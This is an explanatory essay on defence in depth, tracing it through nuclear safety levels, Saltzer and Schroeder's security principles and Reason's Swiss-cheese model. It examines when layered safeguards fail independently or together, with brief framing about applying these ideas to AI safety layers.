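# Defence in depth: Saltzer and Schroeder, the Swiss-cheese model and IEC 61508, and how far they apply to AI safety layers

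## What is defence in depth?

Defence in depth is the practice of guarding a system with several safeguards against the same harm, so that no single failure is enough to cause it. Nuclear engineers, designers of chemical plants and computer security specialists all use it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the term more recently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its approach to safety and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. *Building Internet Firewalls*, in its section *Defense in Depth*, gives the everyday example of a front door with both a doorknob lock and a deadbolt. Each safeguard is a layer, and the layers that protect against one harm form a stack. Older writers also speak of barriers, levels or lines of defence.

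Engineers seldom rely on a single safeguard, even an extremely good one. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a history compiled for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains why using the example of a ship. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, however much effort goes into making that one reliable. Losing all power is less likely still if the engines are of different types, such as nuclear steam and diesel. Engineers call the use of spare engines redundancy and the mixture of types diversity. Diversity protects against some failures that redundancy alone does not. For example, a bad load of diesel fuel will stop all four engines if they are all diesel.

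Layers also act at different moments. In a factory, keeping solvents away from hot surfaces prevents a fire. A smoke alarm detects a fire that starts anyway, fire doors contain it in one room, and an evacuation plan mitigates the harm by getting people out if the doors do not hold. An alarm protects people only if someone acts on it, so layers that detect depend on what comes after them. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes this point about the physical protection of nuclear sites, where successive barriers all serve to detect or delay an intruder until somebody responds. If nobody responds, all the barriers are useless, even though they look like separate layers.

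### The five levels in a nuclear plant

Nuclear power has the most fully worked-out scheme. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set it out in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which engineers usually cite as INSAG-10. A typical water-cooled reactor keeps its radioactive material behind four physical barriers: the fuel material itself, the metal cladding around it, the walls of the cooling circuit and the containment structure. An accident can break these barriers, so five levels of equipment and procedures protect them. Each level after the first is there in case the one before it fails.

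| Level | Aim | What it assumes has already gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | The plant has left its normal state in spite of careful design |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | The control systems did not bring the plant back, and an accident has begun |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | The safety systems have failed, or the event exceeds anything in the design |
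| 5 | Protect the public from released radioactivity | A significant release has occurred |

A coolant pipe illustrates how the levels follow one another. At Level 1, good material, generous margins and regular maintenance should keep the pipe sound for the life of the plant. Level 2 is based on the assumption that something will degrade anyway. Instruments alert the control room to the fault, and automatic systems limit power, pressure or temperature while recovery is still possible. At Level 3 the pipe has broken, and the reactor protection system starts the emergency equipment to prevent damage to the core and keep radioactive material inside the containment. At Level 4 that equipment has failed too, perhaps every redundant copy at once, and the staff must use whatever is at hand. The IAEA advisers mention feeding the steam generators from any source of fresh water. At Level 5 large amounts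 of radioactive material have escaped, and the authorities shelter or evacuate people and control their food.

Prevention has priority in this scheme because a plant becomes less predictable the further it moves from its normal state. Measures that prevent that movement therefore generally work better than measures that deal with it afterwards. An operator also may not use one level to compensate for a deficiency in another. Having several levels does not justify running the plant while one is missing, and accident management at Level 4 does not excuse poor design at earlier levels.

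The IAEA advisers call the independence of the levels a key element of defence in depth, but acknowledge that it is sometimes hard to achieve. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to handle it. For a few events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, independent levels may not be feasible, and engineers can only add precautions such as better materials, inspections and larger margins. Nearly three decades later, the advisers returned to the subject for a new class of small reactors in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024). They kept the concept and the number of levels, but concluded from experience that the practice needed strengthening, and put adequate independence first on their list of improvements. Small reactors on one site may share a control room or a pool for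 spent fuel, so a failure in a shared facility can affect all of them.

### From trenches to reactors to computer networks

Defence in depth began as a military term. Drouin and colleagues trace the idea to an old strategy of delaying an opponent with several lines of defence instead of trying to stop him at a single strong one. In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, credits the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that attackers who breached the front line would not get through the whole defence.

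Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military vocabulary. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. The final line was a "last ditch" shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the people running it. By 1957, an official American study of reactor accidents was using the phrase "multiple lines of defense". According to Wellock's account for the NRC, the phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared in 1958, again at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

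Early versions of defence in depth generally had three levels, and engineers added much of the rest in response to severe accidents. The partial core meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 showed how operators, instruments and equipment could fail in combination, and engineers then added accident management and emergency response. Drouin and colleagues report that the official task force on the accident concluded that any level of prevention is only effective up to a point, partly because there might be undetected common modes of failure, which are ways that supposedly separate equipment can fail together.

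The term entered computer security in the 1990s. The CyberWire's *prior research on cybersecurity first principles* credits the computer scientist Fred Cohen with the first papers to use it there, early in that decade. Around 2000 the US Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the American armed forces, issued a brochure on defence in depth for military information systems. It compared them to medieval castles, whose builders responded to new kinds of attack by adding walls, ditches and gatehouses. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, later described the strategy on its website in much the same words, saying that an adversary who breaks one barrier should promptly meet another, and so on until the attack ends. The Joint Staff also warned that repeating one method on successive barriers may not work against an attacker who has several methods, so the strengths of one safeguard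 should offset the weaknesses of another.

The term has been borrowed so often that it has no single agreed meaning. Drouin and colleagues found that definitions vary even within the NRC, and that they leave open whether several identical sets of equipment inside one safety system count as separate layers. If they do, an operator who installs the same filter twice would have achieved defence in depth.

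### Accidents, attacks and built-in faults

In engineering, safety means protection against harm that nobody intends, such as harm from a worn valve, a storm or a tired operator. Security means protection against people who intend harm. The same wall may serve both purposes, but the reasoning behind it differs, because a burglar can choose the weakest window, while the force of an earthquake doesn't depend on where a building is weak. A safety engineer can therefore estimate how often each dangerous condition will arise and concentrate on the likely ones. A security engineer has to assume that an attacker will look for the rare condition that defeats the safeguard, then cause it at will.

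Many systems need both kinds of protection. The Joint Staff listed natural events, man-made physical hazards and human actors as threats to the same computers, and its human actors included careless insiders who mean no harm. A failure rate measured under ordinary use may still describe accidents well, but it is a poor guide to attacks because the attacker chooses which cases the layer has to handle.

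Engineers also classify failures by their cause. A random hardware failure results from physical wear or chance, as when a relay corrodes or a pump seizes. A manufacturer who has observed thousands of relays can state their failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or procedure, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Suppose a tank bursts at 180 bar, but someone has specified that its pressure alarm should sound at 200 bar. However new and well made the alarm is, it will not sound before the tank bursts, and neither will a second alarm built to the same specification.

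All software faults are systematic. Code does not wear out, and a program in the same state with the same input will repeat the same mistake. The fault can look random because the triggering input may arrive at irregular times, but installing another copy of the program will not help. Different causes of failure need different remedies. For high reliability in nuclear safety systems, the IAEA advisers ask for redundancy, for physical separation so that one hazard cannot destroy every copy, and for diversity to protect against errors of design, manufacture or maintenance. They also say that probability calculations capture software reliability and common-cause effects badly, and want designers to limit the influence of both by other means.

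### The multiplication argument

The case for adding layers rests on a short piece of arithmetic. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. Take two layers that each miss 10% of cases, and let a case cause harm only if it passes both. If the layers are independent, their joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

Two mediocre layers can protect a system as well as one good layer, and adding more quickly reduces the chance that all of them fail. Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, any one of which would be enough to keep the system safe. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is one in ten billion.

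The 1% joint miss rate assumes that the two layers above are independent, meaning that knowing one has failed does not change the probability that the other fails. If 1,000 harmful cases are sent to the first layer, 100 get through. To reach 1%, the second layer must miss only 10 of those 100, the same share that it misses in general. But those 100 cases have already got past one layer. If they are hard to catch for a reason that affects both layers, the second might miss 50 of them, which makes the joint miss rate 5%. If it misses all 100, the joint rate is 10% and the second layer adds no protection. In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques with perfectly correlated failures leave the probability of disaster at 0.1, ten times higher than with the single technique they began with.

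Independence also makes it easier to prove that a system is safe. The IAEA advisers point out that with several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, and that people can observe moderate failure rates. A tester needs tens of thousands of trials to show that a single layer misses no more than one case in 10,000, but only hundreds to show that each of two layers misses no more than one in 100. However, separate tests of each layer don't show whether both miss the same cases, so a tester who multiplies the two miss rates is assuming that the layers are independent, which is the assumption that most needs checking.

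### Three classic sources and a new kind of system

Most of the vocabulary for building and judging layered safeguards comes from three older bodies of work. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. People had begun to share computers, and they wanted to know how to stop one user from reading or altering another's information without permission. Their answer includes a short list of design principles that security courses still teach.

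James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, came to the subject by studying human error. In books and articles from 1990 onwards, he asked why disasters happen in organisations that have many defences against them. He pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident passing through where the holes line up. This became one of the best-known images in safety work.

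IEC 61508 is an engineering standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission issued in parts from 1998 and revised in 2010. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable equipment that people's safety depends on, such as a controller that must shut a valve before a tank bursts, and addresses how much that equipment can be trusted.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, the Swiss-cheese model and IEC 61508 all predate the systems to which AI developers now want to apply them. A language model is a computer program trained by an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text well. Further training steers it towards following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Nobody writes its responses by hand, and its developers learn what it will do largely by testing it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser,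 an email account or a program that runs code. Software carries out the action that the model's output specifies, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends, so an error can delete a file or send a payment as well as produce a bad sentence. Developers often use another language model, called a judge model, to decide whether a request, an answer or an action should go ahead, which makes the safeguard the same kind of program as the model it checks.

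## What do Saltzer and Schroeder's principles require?

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* deals with time-sharing systems, in which many people used one expensive computer at the same time from separate terminals. In one example, an airline booking system lets a reservation agent make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he supplies, but only a boarding agent can print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

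In this setting the intruder may be a legitimate user. He might read or alter information without permission, or stop other people from using the machine, for example by crashing it. Many of the most widely used commercial systems of 1975 could not keep a determined user away from anything stored on them. Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT and Honeywell built with security as a serious aim, was among the exceptions. In a 1974 article, Saltzer described its protection mechanisms and five design principles he saw in them. According to Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer and Schroeder expanded this article into their 1975 tutorial, which has eight principles.

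### Why a list of principles

In 1975 nobody had a method for keeping flaws out of a large general-purpose system. People had tried to break into many such systems as an exercise, and had got into all of them. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, security was difficult to achieve because preventing every unauthorised action is a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, a designer must show that he has anticipated every possible threat.

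Saltzer and Kaashoek's textbook *Principles of Computer System Design* (2009) illustrates this with two users, Alice and Lucifer. The designer can check that Alice can read a file by asking her to try, since she will complain if she can't. To check that Lucifer can't read it, the designer has to find and block every route he might take, and Lucifer has no reason to report one that the designer missed. Saltzer and Schroeder write that, for protection, "testing by sample cases provides almost no information".

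Saltzer and Schroeder's principles tend to reduce the number of flaws and the harm each can do. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principles "serve best as warnings", not as absolute rules. If part of a design violates a principle, the designer should review that part and either deal with any resulting trouble or establish that it is unimportant.

### The eight principles

Bishop (2018), in *Computer Security Art and Science*, traces the principles to two underlying ideas, simplicity and restriction.

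Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This helps in any program, but it matters more for protection because mistakes there don't show up in ordinary use. People complain when a payroll fault produces wrong payslips, but a fault that lets an accountant open medical records has no visible effect, since accountants don't normally try to open them. Someone has to find such faults by reading the code line by line, which is feasible for a password check of 200 lines but not for one spread through 200,000.

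Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. Suppose a company lists the people who may open its salary folder. If the administrator forgets a new payroll clerk, the clerk can't open the folder and soon reports the mistake. If the company instead lists the people who may not open the folder and the administrator forgets one of them, that person can read everyone's salary and nobody notices. In a large system somebody will always overlook a few files or people, so it is safer for an oversight to cause a refusal.

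Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify where each request came from. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Smith raises the case of a file whose permissions change after someone has opened it. If the system checks only when the file is opened, an employee can go on reading it after her manager has withdrawn her permission.

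Open design requires that a system's design not be secret. Security should depend instead on a key or password, which is easier to protect. Many people can then review the design without weakening security, and the design of a widely distributed system wouldn't stay secret anyway. Modern encryption follows this principle. For example, the NSA encrypts classified information with the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose developers refined it in an open process and published the tests and analyses behind its selection.

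Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a 1975 footnote, reproduced in *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), that people with a military background often disagreed with open design. Most of them accepted that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but some still wanted to keep the design secret because this could make an attack more expensive and more likely to be detected. They were in effect treating secrecy as an additional layer. Openness also achieves little if the right people don't examine the design. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe an early security standard for wireless networks whose committee charged its members a substantial fee, which apparently kept security researchers away. When researchers examined the finished standard, they immediately found several problems.

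Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, which different people, programs or organisations can hold. Banks already used this idea for safe-deposit boxes when the computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973. In many companies' online banking, one employee enters a payment and another must approve it, so a fraudster who deceives only the first cannot move the money.

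Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges their job needs. Suppose an administrator reads her email from an ordinary account and switches to an administrator's account only to install software. If she opens an infected attachment, the malicious program can damage her own files but has no authority to alter the operating system. Least privilege therefore limits the damage from an infection, and it also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege.

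The principle of least common mechanism is to minimise the mechanisms that users share and all depend on. A mistake in a shared mechanism can harm everyone, and the mechanism can also carry information between users who should be separate. For example, a computer that is short of memory moves data to disk and back, which is called paging. A program can send a message by varying how often it pages, and an outsider who observes the pattern can read the message without access to the program's files. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore preferred to supply a new function as a library routine, which each user can treat as his own, rather than build it into the supervisor, the privileged program that controls all the others. A user who distrusts the routine can replace it or do without it.

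The last of the eight principles, psychological acceptability, requires protection to be so easy to use that people routinely apply it correctly. It should also match their own picture of what they want to protect. Smith thinks passwords fail this standard. Users have been told for decades to choose passwords that are hard to guess and not to reuse them, but many still choose weak passwords and use them in more than one place.

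### Two principles borrowed from physical security

Analysts of physical security had suggested two further principles. Saltzer and Schroeder included them but thought that they applied only imperfectly to computers.

The work factor is the effort needed to get past a mechanism, which a designer can compare with the attacker's resources. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords of four letters. Someone who types one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million per second would need less than half a second. This calculation works only if the attacker has to try the possibilities one by one, and many computer protections cannot be defeated that way. The attacker must wait for a hardware failure or search for a mistake in the implementation, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take.

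Compromise recording means ensuring that a break-in leaves a trace, instead of using more elaborate measures to prevent it. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but he will damage the cabinet and the next user will notice. This can be enough if the owner can make the stolen information worthless, as when an army replaces a battle plan that the enemy has seen. Many computers of the time recorded when each file was last used, which could serve the same purpose. However, breaking into a computer usually causes no physical damage, and a clever intruder can alter the record.

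### What the principles imply about layers

Defence in depth is not one of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, but separation of privilege comes closest to it. They write that once different parties hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. This benefit depends on keeping the keys separate. If both employees in the banking example approve payments from the same infected computer, an attacker who controls that computer may be able to act as both of them.

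Least common mechanism is a warning against this kind of sharing. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of users who might harm one another, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards, because a fault in something two layers depend on can defeat both. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. Smith writes that defence in depth echoes least common mechanism but addresses a separate problem.

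Economy of mechanism counts against adding unnecessary layers. Each new layer is more code to inspect and may contain faults of its own. A fault in a layer that can only refuse requests may do no worse than block legitimate work or fail to stop an attack, but a fault in one that runs with high privileges could give an attacker a new way into the system.

Economy can also favour using one mechanism for two jobs. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a supervisor that protects itself from users' programs with the same hardware that keeps the users apart. This leaves less to inspect, but a fault in that hardware could remove both protections. They knew that such a fault might go unnoticed indefinitely, because ordinary use may never include an attempt at forbidden access. They describe an experimental system by Robert Fabry in which independent hardware and software duplicated every operating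 system decision that could affect protection.

### Two checks on one file

A problem from later in the 1975 paper shows how these principles conflict. Suppose Anna owns a file of prices for an unannounced product. Its access list names the people who may open it, and Anna can change the list. She then runs a program that someone else wrote. Because the program runs with Anna's authority, it can read the prices, copy them into a new file and give that person permission to open the copy. The access list has worked as designed. Adding a second, identical access list would not help, because it would allow the same actions.

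Saltzer and Schroeder considered adding a second access list system with a different pattern of control, and allowing access only if both systems agree. If an administrator controls the second list, a program acting for a user cannot use that user's authority to let an outsider in. The second layer is useful here because it blocks access that the first cannot.

With two fully general systems, someone also has to keep two lists correct for every file and inspect the code of both systems. A user who cannot open a file may not know which list is responsible. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that a fully general second list "may be more elaborate than necessary". The few designers who had built systems with two sets of rules took advantage of the second set usually being simple, such as a division of all work into six isolated compartments.

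Short labels on each file are enough to express rules like these. Anna's file might carry two labels, one for pricing policy and one for new products. Only people with clearance for both compartments can read it. A program working in those two compartments can write only to files with exactly those two labels, so if it copies Anna's file, the program's author cannot read the copy without clearance. The designer now has two layers that work differently, and the second is small enough to inspect closely.

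Both layers still rely on the computer to identify Anna, so a thief with her password passes both checks for anything she may read. If one supervisor enforces both sets of rules, a flaw in it could disable both. A designer could add a second way of identifying users, or duplicate the checks on separate hardware as Fabry did, but either step would add machinery to build and inspect. Saltzer and Schroeder offer no formula for when to stop, but under their principles a designer should examine what a new layer would share with the existing ones and how much machinery it would add.

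### Which principles survived

Richard Smith, a security consultant and teacher, re-examined the list in 2012 after writing an introductory textbook whose principles differed from it. He also looked at twelve other textbooks and the standards for security courses. His verdicts are the judgments of an experienced observer, and he did not measure how often real systems follow each principle. The table compares his verdicts with the 2009 textbook by Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek.

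| Principle | Practice in 2012, according to Smith | Treatment by Saltzer and Kaashoek |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Left behind | Kept |
| Fail-safe defaults | Thrives, often as "deny by default" | Kept |
| Complete mediation | Left behind | Kept, as the main basis of security |
| Open design | Thrives | Kept, with a new principle of having few secrets |
| Separation of privilege | Thrives, often as "separation of duty" | Not among the listed principles |
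| Least privilege | Thrives | Kept |
| Least common mechanism | Thrives, mostly by default | Kept |
| Psychological acceptability | Left behind | Restated as "least astonishment" |
| Work factor | Widely accepted | Not among the listed principles |
| Compromise recording | Widely accepted, as event logging | Not a listed principle, but they require audit trails |

Smith thinks simplicity lost out because there is no market for it. Software companies attract buyers with new features, and each feature makes the system more complex. Much free software goes through the same cycle. Ease of use matters more than it once did, but cost often overrides it. Least common mechanism succeeded mostly because computers became so cheap that people stopped sharing them, not because of the principle itself. If sharing became the cheaper option again, this protection could disappear without anyone deciding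 to give it up.

Smith's case against complete mediation is weaker. He calls the principle sensible but obsolete, because network security now consists of separate firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to make the whole decision. But the 1975 rule says that every access must be checked, not that one device must do all the checking, so several filters could satisfy it together if no message could avoid them. Saltzer and Kaashoek still build their security model on complete mediation, and warn about routes that bypass the check, such as a forgotten dial-up modem behind a firewall.

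By the 2000s, defence in depth had become an explicit recommendation. Smith notes in *Security Design Principles*, a longer version of his review, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology included layered security in a list of 33 engineering principles, to ensure "no single point of vulnerability". Defence in depth is also one of the eight principles in his own textbook, where he specifies that the layers should be independent.

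Saltzer and Kaashoek recommend defence in depth because a designer should never believe that a system is completely secure. In their example, a system protects messages all the way from sender to receiver, so the network between them need not be trustworthy. The designer also adds a firewall, which filters traffic between the private network and the public one. If the message protection works correctly, the firewall is unnecessary, and a strict reading of economy of mechanism would rule it out. The firewall is worth having because the message protection may contain a flaw nobody has found. An attacker then has to find a flaw in each mechanism, and the first flaw must also allow the attacker to exploit the second. Saltzer and Kaashoek say that this strategy offers no guarantees but "seems to be effective in practice", though they give no measurements to support this.

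Smith later pointed out that the original list reflects an assumption engineers made in the 1970s, that they could build a computer system with a given property and it would keep that property as long as people operated it correctly. Modern systems keep changing after their designers have finished, and they can lose their security as they change. Smith therefore added a ninth principle, "Trust, but verify", to the 2016 edition of his textbook. It requires operators to keep logs and to keep checking a system in use for weaknesses and signs of attack.

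## What does the Swiss-cheese model claim, and does it hold?

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to keep flaws out of a system during its design, whereas James Reason started from disasters in systems full of safeguards. In the 1980s these included the gas leak at Bhopal, the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge. Reason (1990) argued in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that such disasters had several causes, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Many of the causes had been present long before anyone noticed trouble.

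The Swiss-cheese model is his picture of how these causes combine. Each slice is a defence, such as an alarm, a trained operator or a procedure, and each hole is a weakness in it. In *Human error*, a short article for doctors, Reason (2000) adds that the holes, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. For example, switching off an alarm for repair opens a hole, and switching it back on closes the hole. An accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up at the same moment.

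*Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), applies the model to surgery on the wrong side of the body. One slice is a convention for marking left and right on X-rays. Another is a rule that someone signs the correct site when the surgeon and patient first meet, and a third is an operating-room check of the records and the signed site. The surgeon cuts in the wrong place only if all three fail for the same patient.

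### Active failures and latent conditions

According to Reason, holes have two sources. Active failures are errors and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots, nurses and control room operators. They take effect at once and usually don't last long. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by earlier decisions of designers, managers and others, and they may lie dormant for years. Reason compared them to germs that live in a body without making it ill until something else weakens it. Even a sensible decision can create a latent condition. For example, a factory might halve its night staff because little happens at night, and leave nobody free to answer an alarm.

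Latent conditions make errors more likely, for example through fatigue or time pressure, and leave lasting holes in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason thought safety staff should concentrate on these conditions because nobody can foresee exactly which slip an operator will make, but an inspector can find a bad alarm before it contributes to an accident. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he therefore saw human error as a problem more for technical managers and regulators than for psychologists.

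Reason's early evidence came from the American nuclear industry. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events. It attributed 52% to human performance, 33% to design and 7% to manufacturing. Reason concluded that people had caused at least 92% of the problems, but that operators had initiated only about 8%. Failure to follow procedures made up 16% of the human-performance causes, or about 8% of all causes, so he seems to have treated an operator's lack of training as the organisation's failure. The result also depends on how far back investigators look. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model and its critics, notes that deeper investigations put more weight on latent conditions.

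### Chernobyl as an example

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test meant to make it safer. Several defences should have prevented this. One was outside review by the Nuclear Safety Committee in Moscow, which had received notice of the test in January but did not step in. Another was emergency core cooling, which the test plan told the operators to switch off. During the test the reactor became increasingly unstable. The operators had to improvise in unfamiliar conditions, and they switched off the remaining safety systems one after another.

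In Reason's terms, the operators' violations were active failures and the immediate trigger. The hole in the emergency cooling came from the plan, which was written before the operators began. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, also points to an earlier cause, the Soviet policy of withholding information about nuclear accidents, even from people in the industry who needed it. He quotes the Soviet nuclear engineer Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years people did not tell each other about accidents at nuclear power stations, so nobody could learn from them. Medvedev gave this as the reason the committee did not intervene. The same secrecy kept operators from learning what had gone wrong elsewhere, so one policy weakened both the review and the people running the test.

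### How the picture lost its causes

Reason invented the model with John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who knew defence in depth from his industry. They met in 1981 at a conference on human error. In 1987, while Reason was struggling with his book *Human Error*, they sketched the first version on a napkin in a pub. Reason told Larouzee and Le Coze that "John started to draw overlapping planes, and I put in the holes".

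Only some of the planes in that first version were defences. The planes came from Wreathall's description of any productive organisation, which had senior decision makers at one end and defences at the other. Reason used it to show how the effects of a poor decision at the top could pass through the organisation and lead to an unsafe act. He revised the picture several times over the next ten years or so, partly through studying accident reports and consulting for industry. The Challenger accident, for example, showed that management decisions could damage the defences without any error by the crew. On Wreathall's advice, Reason also replaced "latent failures" with "latent conditions", because a reasonable decision can leave a weakness too. The Swiss-cheese image came from Rob Lee, an Australian air safety official, in the early 1990s.

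| Version | What the planes or slices represent | Where the picture shows the causes of the holes |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Senior decisions, line management, preconditions for work, the work itself, and defences | In the planes before the defences |
| 1993 | Parts of the organisation, as before | As before, with a new direct path from management decisions to the defences |
| 1997, full version | Defences only | In a triangle below the defences, containing the organisation, the workplace and unsafe acts |
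| 1997, simple version | Defences only | Labels separate active failures from latent conditions, without showing where either came from |
| 2000 | Defences only | Nowhere |

The famous version of Reason's picture is from 2000. He simplified it for doctors, who knew less about this kind of research than people in aviation or nuclear power. His article still explains latent conditions, but the picture does not show them.

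### Bad luck or a shared cause

The holes might line up by chance. In the surgery example, a technician could mislabel an X-ray, an emergency could call the surgeon away before anyone signs the site, and a nurse could skip the last check because a record is missing. These lapses are unrelated but happen to affect the same patient. Reason (2000) suggests this reading when he describes moving holes that "momentarily line up". Perneger (2005) states in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the holes open and close at random. If he is right, the multiplication argument applies and an extra slice makes accidents much rarer.

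The holes might also line up because of a shared cause. Suppose the hospital shortens the gaps between operations. The technician, the surgeon and the nurse all have to hurry, so all three checks get worse. A fourth check by the same hurried staff would add little, and managers would do better to restore the time between operations.

In his 1998 paper, Reason explains disasters in well-defended systems mainly by a shared cause. The defences are varied and spread throughout an organisation, so only something equally widespread can weaken them all. He thought the most likely candidate was safety culture, the beliefs and habits about danger that people in an organisation share. A poor culture leads to more errors and violations and creates more long-lasting holes in the defences. Worst of all, it lets people leave known holes open. For example, shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London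 managers noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore office's dealings, and the group treasurer later said there was always something more pressing to deal with.

Reason describes how Royal Navy captains between the 1860s and the 1880s won promotion by having the shiniest ships. Their crews took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept water out. A warship has many such doors so that one leak will not flood the whole hull. An engineer who assumed that the doors would fail independently would have overestimated the ship's safety, because the same polishing had ruined many of them.

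This is the more important part of Reason's theory because chance alone can hardly explain disasters in systems with many good defences. The sociologist Hopkins (2023) makes this point in his defence of the model, *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*. He says major accidents happen because barriers that people thought were in place were not, and that a small number of organisational causes may explain this.

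Reason went too far in writing that only culture can affect all the slices, because floods and shared specification errors can do so even in a well-run plant. His evidence for the role of culture also comes mostly from organisations that had already suffered a disaster. He cites one comparison, a 1983 study by Kjellén of safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. Top managers' concern with safety best separated the two groups, followed by an effective system for collecting safety information.

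Reason also thought that having many layers could make weaknesses harder to notice. Layers make accidents rarer, but they also make a system harder for its operators to understand. A miner can see the danger he works in, but a control room operator may go years without seeing anything go wrong, and people in that position tend to assume that nothing will. Meanwhile, holes can accumulate that no single person knows about.

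The 2000 picture shows none of this. Its slices are unconnected, and it has no place for the hospital's timetable or the Navy's rules for promotion. Someone who has only the picture will naturally conclude that the holes line up by bad luck and that the remedy is to add another slice.

### How professionals read the picture

Perneger tested whether people who use the model agree on what it means. He gave a questionnaire to visitors at a healthcare quality conference in Amsterdam and also posted it online. The questionnaire showed the picture from 2000 without its labels and offered several interpretations of each part. He analysed the answers of the 85 people who said they knew the model well or fairly well. Nearly nine in ten of them found the model useful.

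Respondents gave the answer Perneger considered correct for an average of 15.3 of 23 statements, when guessing would have produced 11.5. About 64% recognised a hole as a weakness in the defences, but only 31% saw that an active error is one of the holes. Fewer than half read the arrow as the path from a hazard to a patient's injury. As ways to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice.

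The survey is small, and its volunteers probably knew more about safety than most of their colleagues. Perneger also decided himself which answers were correct, and some of the "wrong" ones may reflect earlier versions of the model, since unsafe acts had their own plane in the 1990 diagram. Even so, the survey is good evidence that people use "Swiss cheese" to mean different things. None of the questions asked why the holes line up, so the survey doesn't show how many respondents thought they line up by chance.

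### Leveson's rival account

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, thinks the Swiss-cheese model is obsolete. She calls it a new version of the domino model, which the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. Heinrich drew an accident as a row of five dominoes, from a person's ancestry and social environment to an injury, in which the first to fall knocks down the rest. Leveson also objects that the Swiss-cheese model assumes that barriers are independent and ignores every underlying cause except a lack of barriers.

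Her alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe as long as the people and machines controlling it keep it within certain limits. For example, a train's doors must stay locked while it is moving. To enforce this, a controller needs feedback and an accurate picture of what the train is doing. Managers and regulators are controllers too, and they need feedback from the people below them. An accident means that control was inadequate somewhere, even if nothing broke.

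Suppose software unlocks a train's doors whenever a sensor shows that the wheels have stopped turning. On an icy track, the driver brakes hard, and the wheels lock and slide. The sensor correctly reports that they are not turning, and the software unlocks the doors while the train is still moving. Every part has met its specification, and the danger comes from how the parts interact.

After an accident, an investigator could call the specification a latent condition and draw it as a hole. But a designer who checked each part separately would have found nothing wrong. Using STAMP, she would ask what information the software relies on and when it could be misleading, and so have a better chance of finding the problem before a passenger falls from a train.

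Hopkins replies that Leveson has misread Reason. In a row of dominoes, the first fall is sufficient to cause the last. Reason's model differs because one failure does not cause the next. Each failure is necessary but not sufficient, since any one working barrier would have prevented the accident. Reason also traces errors back to decisions that managers may have made years earlier, so he does not ignore underlying causes.

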